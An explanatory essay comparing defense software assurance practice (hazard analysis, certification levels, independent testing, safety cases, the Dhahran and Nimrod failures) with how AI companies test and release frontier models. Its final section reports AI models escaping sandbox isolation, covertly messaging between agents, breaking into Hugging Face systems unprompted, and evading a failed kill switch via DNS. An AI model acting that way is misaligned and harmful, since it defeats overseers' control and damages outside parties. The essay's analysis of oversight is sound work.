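# How the move from defense to commercial funding changed assurance norms for AI systems

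## What assurance means, and how AI's funding moved from the military to companies

Assurance is the work of using evidence to justify confidence that a system is safe and does what it should. An assurance norm is a habit or rule that determines what evidence an AI developer must provide, to whom, and before which decision, such as whether to use the system.

The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025) supplied most of the money for AI work in the United States from the 1960s into the 1990s. Private companies pay for today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and largely decide for themselves when a model is ready. The change in funding may have caused assurance norms to change, but this is hard to establish.

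### The basic terms

Engineers distinguish strictly between verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, while validation checks that it serves its purpose in the setting where people will use it. Suppose a hospital orders a program that must warn the nurse within one second whenever a dose exceeds the limit in a table. The supplier runs ten thousand test prescriptions and gets the right result on every one. The hospital then installs the program on a children's ward, but the table lists adult limits, so no warning appears for doses that could kill a child. The program has passed verification but would fail validation. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the fault is in the specification.

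Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a system meets a stated standard and that people may use it. Release is a developer's own decision to make a system available to other people, and unlike certification, it requires neither a written standard nor somebody with the power to refuse. A company may test a model for months and hold it back for good reasons, but the company that weighs the evidence also profits from a decision to release.

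Every such decision depends on some idea of how safe is safe enough. Engineers use the term "risk threshold" for the level above which someone must act and below which people may accept the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the practice of setting such thresholds to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear plants of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he took to be roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He held that in a democracy, technologists should only measure the risk, and society's decision-makers should set the threshold.

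Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argue that AI companies have taken over both jobs. But Starr thought that military organizations, like autocracies, tend to set thresholds that protect the institution at the expense of the individual, so his work gives little support to treating the military as the model of good practice.

### Who paid for AI

Private money paid for AI's founding event, the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 and companies paid for their own researchers to attend. Military funding soon followed. The Air Force, through the RAND Corporation, paid for nearly all of the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J.C. Shaw that many regard as the first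 successful AI program. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research then funded most of Newell and Simon's work until the early 1960s.

The terms of military funding could be very loose. At MIT, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started their AI project in 1957 on a spoken agreement with the director of a military-funded laboratory. They got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return agreed to supervise some graduate students.

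Military funding grew in 1962, when the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) opened an office for computing research. The Pentagon had created ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, to fund long-range and risky work. The computing office's budget was $9 million in 1962, $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970. AI was only one of the office's interests, but ARPA provided most U.S. AI funding from the 1960s through the 1990s. Project MAC, ARPA's large computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

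Congress tried to tighten this in November 1969. The Mansfield Amendment barred the Pentagon from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Its direct effect was small, although histories of AI often treat it as a turning point. According to *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a June 1970 report by Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, the armed services reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434. Of these, 220 had funding for that fiscal year, totaling $8.8 million, or about 2% of the research funds available. The Navy, for example, gave up a 14-year study of tooth decay, reasoning that most sailors do not serve long enough for it to matter. ARPA read the law more broadly than the services did and disqualified nothing. Because the Pentagon had issued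 no criteria for applying the rule, judgments differed even within the Army. Its field offices disqualified 28 projects with current funding, and headquarters reinstated 14 of them.

The amendment's indirect effect was probably larger than its direct one. The National Research Council says the amendment was short-lived but sent researchers a strong signal that they would have to show military relevance, and that it shortened the time horizons of defense research. Pentagon funding for mathematics and computer science fell to a two-decade low in 1975. The amendment was not the only cause, since the Vietnam War was also putting pressure on research budgets.

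Large-scale funding returned with the Strategic Computing program, on which DARPA spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). Unlike earlier funding, the program targeted three military applications: an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. About 60% of the funds went to industry, much of it to established defense contractors. Total federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. The Pentagon's share was about 84% in both years, based on the sum of the National Research Council's figures for basic and applied work. Roland and Shiman conclude that the program never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, though it had some remarkable technical successes. Funding then declined again, and the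 DARPA budget line that included its basic AI research fell from $35 million a year in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

Companies took the lead during the deep learning boom that began around 2012. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), which examined 173 notable language and vision models, found that universities still produced most of the record-setting ones at the start of that period. In 2022, industry teams produced 25 and academic teams produced two. The main reason was the price of computing power. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the largest model an academic-led team had trained by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels) used less than 1% of the computing power used for industry's largest model, even with the help of a national laboratory's supercomputers. Researchers moved to industry because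 it had the computing power. About 70% of new PhDs now go straight to industry, according to research that *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews. In 2025, industry produced 87 notable new models and academia produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Such counts sort models by who built them, which is only a rough guide to who paid for them. The National Research Council found that universities got the vast majority of their computing research money from the federal government. Part of that money, however, came from civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation. Funding therefore shifted in two steps, first from military to mixed public sources and then from public to commercial ones, and the second shift was much larger.

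The companies' spending on buildings and equipment shows how large commercial funding has become. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter alone they spent over $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the 2026 total at nearly three times the 2024 level. At that rate, the four companies spend the equivalent of the entire 1988 federal AI research budget in under four hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the growth because it ignores inflation and compares research grants with data centers, many of which serve paying customers. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* provides a closer comparison, with about $20.4 billion in US government AI contracts and grants from 2013 to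 2024, against $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone.

The Pentagon is still by far the largest federal buyer of AI. It accounts for 98.9% of the potential value of federal AI contracts in 2026, or $90.7 billion (Brookings, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, 2026), though potential value is a ceiling that the government may never reach. But the Pentagon's position has changed. When it gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025 (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025), it was buying from firms that already had models and other customers.

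### How a funder could shape the norms

Funding arguably shaped assurance norms by determining who demands evidence that a system works, and when. A military customer writes its requirements into a contract, runs an acceptance test against them on delivery, and can withhold payment if the system fails. The supplier therefore has to show an outside party that the system works before it gets paid. A company selling to the public has millions of users who each pay little or nothing, and none of them can negotiate a test, so the company chooses what to measure and what counts as passing. If a fault turns up after release, the company can send out a patch the following week, so finding faults late costs it much less than it would cost a missile maker.

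Outsiders' limited access to AI models fits this account. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and Stanford HAI notes that such secrecy limits anyone else's ability to check safety claims. A large customer could make access a condition of purchase, which an individual subscriber cannot. The timing fits less well, because in 2020, well into industry's rise, models with open training code were still about as common as models without it. Something other than the source of funds must have changed since then, and competition between the companies is an obvious candidate.

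The older history poses a bigger problem for the argument, because paying for research is different from buying a product. The National Research Council writes that typical Pentagon research contracts involved close monitoring and careful adherence to specifications, but that ARPA deliberately avoided working that way. It hired program managers from the research community, often academics on a two-year tour, and a manager with a good idea had to convince only two people before work could start. The military was a patron to most AI researchers of the 1960s, but it was a customer when it bought equipment for SAGE, the air-defense network of the 1950s and early 1960s. The Air Force bought computers for 23 command centers and put two in each, one running live and the other on standby in case the first failed. The same department could demand that level of reliability from one supplier while asking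 almost nothing of another.

Roland and Shiman encountered this distinction themselves, because DARPA had commissioned their history. Their university wanted a contract that promised their "best effort", as is usual in research, but DARPA, through its agents, insisted on an "acceptable" manuscript. The two sides took eight months to agree on terms, and the dispute resumed when the contract came up for renewal. A best-effort contract pays for honest work whatever the result, while an acceptance clause lets the funder reject the work. The argument depends on the funder having that leverage, so it matters which kind of contract paid for AI.

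Factors other than funding may also explain the change in assurance norms. Private money pays for the development of most passenger aircraft, but the law requires a regulator to certify a design before any airline may fly it, regardless of who funded it. The technology also changed while funding was moving from the military to companies. A specification presupposes a definite use, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves complain that AI developers rarely state precisely what their systems are for. Without such a statement, even a demanding customer would have trouble writing an acceptance test.

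The link between funder and norm is therefore a hypothesis that can be checked against the record. If it is right, military-funded AI projects should show written requirements and tests with consequences, at least where the Pentagon meant to field the result. Companies should also accept stricter demands when selling to the Pentagon than when selling to the public. If the technology matters more than the source of funding, the Pentagon should find general-purpose models about as hard to specify and test as everyone else does, however strict its contracts.

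## How defense software is tested, certified and argued to be safe

The Pentagon reserves its most extensive testing rules for major weapon programs. A hypothetical program shows how these rules work together. The Army wants software for an air-defense battery, which has a radar, several missile launchers and a crew in a control van. The software would classify each object on the radar as a hostile missile, a hostile aircraft or a friend, and recommend whether to fire. A crew member would decide, often within seconds.

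Work begins with written requirements that are specific enough to test. One might demand that the software correctly classify 99% of ballistic missiles within four seconds of detection, with 50 objects on the screen, after 72 hours of continuous operation. "Identify hostile missiles reliably" would be useless as a requirement, because no test could prove that the software had failed to meet it.

### Finding hazards and accepting risks

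A supplier could meet every requirement and still deliver something dangerous, so the program also needs a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways the system could cause harm. The method comes from the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The program team considers the hardware, the software, the operators and the setting, and reviews accident records from similar systems. For example, the software might label a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile, leading the crew to shoot it down. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both airmen.

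The team determines the risk level by rating how bad the accident could be and how likely it is. The most severe category, "Catastrophic", covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. Two lower categories cover lesser harms. The likelihood ratings range from "Frequent" down to "Improbable", which generally means less than one in a million.

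| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Shooting down a friendly aircraft has a severity rating of Catastrophic. If the team expects it to happen sometime in the life of an air-defense battery, the probability is Occasional and the risk is High. The team must then look for ways to reduce the risk, in a fixed order of preference. The first choice is a design that eliminates the hazard, such as a battery that can engage only objects on a ballistic path, which no aircraft flies. The second is a design change that makes the accident less likely or less severe. The third is an engineered device, such as a lock that blocks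 any recommendation to fire when the aircraft's transponder sends a friendly reply. Warnings rank fourth, and procedures and training rank last. Teams should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when the hazard could kill.

If the transponder lock lowers the probability to Remote, the risk becomes Serious, and an official has to accept it before the system exposes anyone to it. The Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), assigns Low and Medium risks to the program manager, Serious risks to an official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and High risks to the service's top acquisition official. A representative of the future users must also formally agree to any Serious or High risk.

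Khlaaf and Myers West cite the standard as one that defines thresholds for acceptable risk, but it mostly specifies who can accept a risk. It defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate official "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", so even a High risk is allowed if the right official accepts it. The ratings also depend on judgment. A catastrophic accident that is "likely to occur sometime" is a High risk, while one that is "unlikely, but possible" is a Serious risk, so a slightly more optimistic estimate can move the decision to a less senior official.

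The Pentagon requires the supplier to log each hazard, the measures against it, the proof that they work and the official acceptance of any remaining risk. The government has access to the log and keeps the supporting documents for the life of the system. If an air-defense battery later shoots down a friendly aircraft, investigators can find out who knew about the hazard and who accepted the risk.

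### How much scrutiny the software gets

Probability ratings suit hardware better than software. Engineers can use the failure history of similar bolts to estimate how often a bolt will fail, but new software has no such history. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with how much control the software has.

"Autonomous" software controls dangerous hardware with nobody able to intervene. "Semi-Autonomous" software either controls such hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene, or displays information that requires an operator to act immediately. "Redundant Fault Tolerant" software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, and has several independent safeguards in case it fails. "Influential" software gives operators information they may use but need not act on. The last category is for software with no effect on safety.

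The category and the severity together give an index from 1 to 5. At index 1, engineers must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires neither analysis nor safety tests.

The air-defense software only makes recommendations, so its supplier might classify it as Influential. With a Catastrophic hazard, that gives index 3, and nobody has to analyze the design or the code. But if the crew has six seconds to act and no other source of information, Semi-Autonomous is more accurate, which gives index 1, the same as for software that fires by itself. A human decision-maker should therefore reduce the required scrutiny only if they have the time and information to disagree with the software.

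A program may leave the required work undone, but at index 1 it must then record a High risk. The program manager must either pay for the missing analysis or seek formal acceptance of that risk.

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, binds a supplier only when the contract calls for it. The 2012 edition restored detailed task descriptions that the previous edition had dropped after the Pentagon cut back its use of military standards in 1994. An amended version followed in September 2023, and according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for acquisition staff, teams must now also assess hazards from AI and autonomy. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The options were to revise it or replace it with a civilian one.

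Civil aviation also bases the amount of assurance work on the worst outcome a software failure could cause. Its main software standard is DO-178C, which the nonprofit RTCA published in 2011 and many military aircraft programs also use. The safety assessment for the whole aircraft assigns each piece of software a level from A to E, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

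| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing independent checks | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: likely loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement in the code |
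| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 26 | 2 | No code coverage target |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

As an example of the last column, suppose the code recommends firing if an object is fast, is approaching and sends no friendly reply. One test in which all three conditions are true runs every statement, which is enough for Level C. Level B also needs a test in which the code decides not to fire. Level A requires testers to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which takes four tests: one with all three conditions true, and three with a different condition false each time. If a programmer had left out the check for a friendly reply, the Level C test would still pass and the Level B tests might too, but the Level A tests would expose the error.

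Meeting all 71 objectives does not give a developer a failure rate for the software, because the levels measure how thoroughly the work was done. Safety integrity levels, which industrial control engineers use, do limit how often a safety function may fail. The regulator reviews the evidence before certifying the aircraft.

### Testers who do not answer to the developer

Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design cheaply. The contractor and the government both test the system to find faults and check it against its specification. For the air-defense software, they might replay recorded radar data, simulate a raid by 50 missiles, unplug cables and send corrupted messages.

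Testers on the developer's payroll share its assumptions and deadlines. High-stakes programs may therefore pay a separate body for independent verification and validation. The usual standard for this work is IEEE 1012, published by the professional organization for electrical and electronics engineers (IEEE, 2025). It distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence.

Technical independence means that the checkers did not build the system, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where possible. If both teams tested the air-defense software on the same faulty flight simulator, both would miss the same errors. Managerial independence lets the checkers choose what to examine and report their findings to the customer without the developer's approval. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the checkers' budget and so cannot end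 an awkward inquiry by cutting its funds. The National Academies call independence the most misunderstood feature of this work. They also warn that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut the checking when they should expand it.

In operational testing, ordinary soldiers run the system from the control van. They work at night, with jammed radios and friendly aircraft overhead, while testers check whether the soldiers and software together can defend the base. A classifier that did well on recorded data may do badly in these tests because the crew misreads the display or trusts it too much.

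Until 1983, the armed services largely oversaw the operational testing of their own weapons. Some members of Congress believed that the services were hiding the truth about how new weapons performed. GAO, Congress's auditor, complained in *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, a statement supporting reform, that the data sheets sent to Congress left out test results and system weaknesses. In September 1983, Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Pentagon leaders and the defense industry objected vehemently, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*. GAO later explained that conflicts of interest in the oversight of testing had led to inadequate tests, and that the services had fielded new systems that performed poorly.

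The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* gives the director some protection. The President appoints a civilian to the post without regard to party, and the Senate must confirm the appointment. The President may remove the director but must tell both houses of Congress why.

Another part of the law, in Title 10 of the U.S. Code (Armed Forces), bars a major weapon program from going beyond low-rate production, the small first batches, until it completes its initial operational test. Simulation alone does not count as an operational test. The director must approve the test plan in writing beforehand and later report whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress's defense committees must receive this report exactly as the Secretary of Defense received it before the Pentagon makes its final decision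 on full production. The supplier's employees may not help conduct the test, except in jobs that they would also do in combat.

The director cannot veto a weapon, however. The law requires a report before full production, but the report need not be favorable, so the Pentagon may buy a weapon that the director considers unfit. It may also send a weapon into use before the report is finished, in which case the director must submit the report as soon as practicable. The office has always had opponents. When Congress considered abolishing it in 1995, a senator who had helped write the 1983 law defended it by warning about "guns that do not shoot" (Congressional Record, 1995). In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to cut its civilian staff.

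### Fielding the system and changing it

Suppose the air-defense software tests well, except that the soldiers accept almost every recommendation once the screen shows more than 20 objects. The director reports this, and the Army can then redesign the display, bar crews from using the software in heavy raids, or formally accept the risk and field the system as it is.

An official accepts the risk of a particular version of the software in a particular use. If the enemy changes its missiles six months later and the supplier updates the classifier, the program has to review the hazards again. MIL-STD-882E requires such reviews whenever the software, hardware, users or mission change, for as long as the system is in service. If the risk has increased, an official must accept it again. Engineers also repeat tests the software has already passed, because a correction in one place can cause a fault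 in another.

The Pentagon expected 79 of its major programs to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first working capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Programs often cite problems found in testing as the reason for delays, but GAO says testing often reveals that a program's plans were unrealistic from the start. GAO also faults the Pentagon's policies for its largest programs, which mostly do not require managers to involve testers early or to test in repeated short cycles. As a result, testers find faults late, when fixing them is expensive.

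### The British safety case

The British Ministry of Defence, under its Defence Standard 00-56, requires suppliers to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. An American supplier can comply by completing the tasks listed in the contract, whereas a British supplier has more freedom to choose its methods but must explain why the results justify confidence.

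A small safety case for the air-defense software might start with the claim that the battery will not fire on friendly aircraft when a trained crew operates it at a fixed base. The argument would be that a friendly aircraft identifies itself by transponder, that a lock then blocks any recommendation to fire, and that the lock works even if the classifier is wrong. The evidence would be an analysis showing that the lock and the classifier share no code, and records of 5,000 trials in which the lock worked every time.

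Laying out the argument this way exposes a weakness that a reader of the test records alone could easily miss. The argument depends on a working transponder, and British investigators thought that the Tornado's had probably failed. The 5,000 trials don't address this, because they tested the lock only with working transponders. The supplier would have to add a second safeguard, such as a safe corridor for returning aircraft, or narrow its claim.

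### The clock error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. The computer needed the time in seconds to predict where a missile would appear next, so it multiplied the count by one tenth. But one tenth has endless digits in binary, just as one third does in decimal. The computer could hold only 24 bits of it, which made each tenth of a second about 0.0000000954 seconds too short.

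The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second. An error of 0.0000000954 seconds in each tenth adds up to about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated that this moved the area the radar was searching by 687 meters, which implies a missile traveling at about 2,000 meters per second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift would be about 575 meters. Either shift was large enough for the Patriot to lose its target, which by GAO's figures happened at about 137 meters, after 20 hours.

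Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that programmers had put a more accurate time conversion into some parts of the Patriot software but not others. The computer was comparing two clock readings, so most of the error would have canceled out if every part of the program had made it. Instead, one reading was more accurate than the other, the kind of fault that repeating tests after a change should catch.

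The Army had also received a warning on February 11, when Israeli data showed that the search area shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation. At that rate, the shift would reach 50%, the point at which the Patriot lost its target, after 20 hours. Army officials never did this calculation, because they assumed that no crew would run a battery for so long. They released corrected software on February 16, but it did not reach Dhahran until February 26, the day after the attack. On February 21, they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

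The Army had designed the Patriot to move around Europe, operate for a few hours in one place and shoot down aircraft at up to twice the speed of sound. At Dhahran, it stood still for days and faced missiles at about five times the speed of sound. The system could legitimately have passed tests based on its original use, and the Army ran an endurance test only after the war. The failure was therefore one of validation, because nobody checked the system again when its use changed. A working clock might not have saved the soldiers, since a second GAO report in 1992 found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of the Patriot's engagements during the war.

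### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

Years after Dhahran, a British military aircraft crashed despite having plenty of safety paperwork. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who investigated for the British government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe, a danger that changes to the aircraft's design had created decades earlier.

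BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had finished a safety case for the aircraft only the year before, and it should have identified exactly this kind of danger. Haddon-Cave called its production "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the company that was supposed to give independent advice, endorsed work it had not properly checked. Almost everyone involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for more than 30 years must be safe, and treated the safety case as a formality.

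In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the safety case method itself invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In her view, engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is and give less thought to what could go wrong. She would have them look for ways the system could cause an accident, as hazard analysis does.

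Defenders reply that engineers can build an argument around attempts to defeat it. *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, proposes that engineers list the reasons to doubt each step and gain confidence only as they eliminate them. For the transponder lock, they might doubt the claim itself, because the transponder may fail. They might also doubt the evidence, because the test range may have had unusually clear radio reception, or the reasoning, because 5,000 successes with one type of aircraft may reveal little about other types. Bloomfield and Rushby take a similar approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want engineers to keep looking for doubts until no remaining doubt could plausibly change the decision.

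This method answers Leveson's objection to the form of the argument but does less about the motives of the people who write it. BAE had listed the Nimrod's hazards and left most of them unresolved, and it could have done the same with a list of doubts. The method needs someone who gains nothing from a favorable conclusion and has time to read the whole case. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and usable by the people who operate the aircraft, and he proposed calling them "risk cases".

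### Do these practices reduce accidents?

There is fairly good evidence that independent testing and review find serious faults, but much weaker evidence that any particular standard reduces accidents. Serious accidents are rare, and weapon programs are not randomly assigned to strict or lax rules. *Software for Dependable Systems* (Jackson, Thomas and Millett, 2007), a National Research Council study, also criticizes the lack of systematic reporting of major software failures, which makes it hard to measure whether a policy works.

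Submarines provide the best before-and-after record. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy started SUBSAFE, a program that requires documentary proof for every part that keeps the sea out, along with regular audits by people outside the project. The Navy has since lost one submarine, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Submarine design and training also improved over those decades, so SUBSAFE may not explain the whole improvement. The program also deals mainly with pipes, valves and welds, which are easier to inspect than software.

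Aviation software has a good record too, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to DO-178C and how much to experienced companies, cautious designs and pilots who can take over. Andy German's *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003), which drew on checks of software already in military aircraft, reported no significant difference in fault rates between Level A and Level B software under the previous edition, DO-178B. The finding casts doubt on the value of the extra work required for Level A, but not on the standard as a whole, since both groups had followed most of the same rules.

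The standard also cannot make up for a mistake in the hazard analysis that comes before it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software, working as specified, repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had rated such a malfunction in normal flight as Major rather than Catastrophic, in part because it expected pilots to react correctly within seconds.

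The evidence for safety cases is mostly experience and opinion. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill covered more than 50 sources and interviewed practitioners for a NASA-funded review, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). Many of the practitioners thought that writing the argument had improved their understanding of the system, but the researchers had no controlled comparison of accident rates to draw on.

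The evidence for independent checking is more direct, because reviewers can point to the faults they found. According to NASA, problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station were discovered well into their operation, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on both. NASA's review program has an interest in saying this, but the faults were real, and some such discoveries can affect crew safety.

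Defense programs also often did not follow the rules. In the early 1990s, GAO reviewed software in critical defense systems and found projects that had tested against inaccurate models or never tested the complete system. An accident in such a project would be little evidence of whether the official method works.

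## How companies test and release frontier models

Companies that develop frontier models write and largely run the process for releasing them to the public. They built this process in under eight years, mostly from voluntary promises. In defense, by contrast, an official who does not work for the supplier must accept the risk before software can expose anyone to a serious hazard.

### From GPT-2 to written frameworks

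In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse such as mass-produced fake news. It first released a version with less than a tenth as many parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had identified the risk itself, and it alone decided when the risk was low enough to release the full model.

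In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that insiders and outside experts would test their models before release, and that they would report publicly on what the models could do. That autumn, UK government guidance described a stricter practice, in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance and prepares to pause development if the safeguards for a threshold are not ready. Policies of this kind, called frontier safety frameworks, link a model's measured capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI published its first, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, according to the company's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically cover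 when to run tests, who oversees the policy and what would make the company halt development.

Events in 2025 raised doubts about whether companies were keeping these promises. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testers who once had months to examine a model now sometimes had days. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its system card, the document describing a model's tests and known risks, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model.

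OpenAI also revised its framework that April, reserving the option to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, The Decoder reported. A weapons supplier, by contrast, has to ask its customer to loosen requirements.

### Training and staff use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy document from November 2026, divides the testing and release of frontier models into research, internal deployment (in which staff use the model for real work), and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

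The first two stages matter because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company knows it exists. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR warned that testing before release does not catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use.

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them. They wrote files to an in-house service that stores software components, using it to pass messages between agents (models working through a task on their own) that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They also used the service to reach the internet and break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release,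 so no test tied to a release would have covered it.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. It also rebuilt its research systems so that frontier models train without an internet connection, and it continually has its strongest models try to break out.

The isolation failed again on September 20. A model in training found a gap in the settings for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Stopping the job took two and a half hours, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until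 October 1. It has since built a central system, Control Room, that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, cutting the internet connection would rank above monitoring because it is a design change, while monitoring is closer to a warning. OpenAI needed both measures in September because the design had a flaw.

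Before staff can use a new model, OpenAI tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, because internal use gives the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. A bad result blocks internal use. Some of these tests look for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see what the new model would have done. OpenAI decides whether to allow internal use, and the public learns of the decision later from a section on internal deployment in the system card.

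### The tests before release

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, especially whether it could help someone cause serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It requires safeguards before deployment for a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

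In a defense acceptance test, the Army hopes that its air-defense software will reach the required score, whereas a high score on a capability evaluation means that the developer has more work to do. That gives a company a commercial reason to test less rigorously. METR's comparison found that companies typically promise in their frameworks not to underestimate a model's full abilities. Testers keep that promise partly by switching off the safeguards, which makes the tests themselves hazardous.

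GPT-6 Astra shows how a rating can slow a release. On August 7, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and it expanded its tests. A Critical rating here means that the model, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level, and it released the model two days later.

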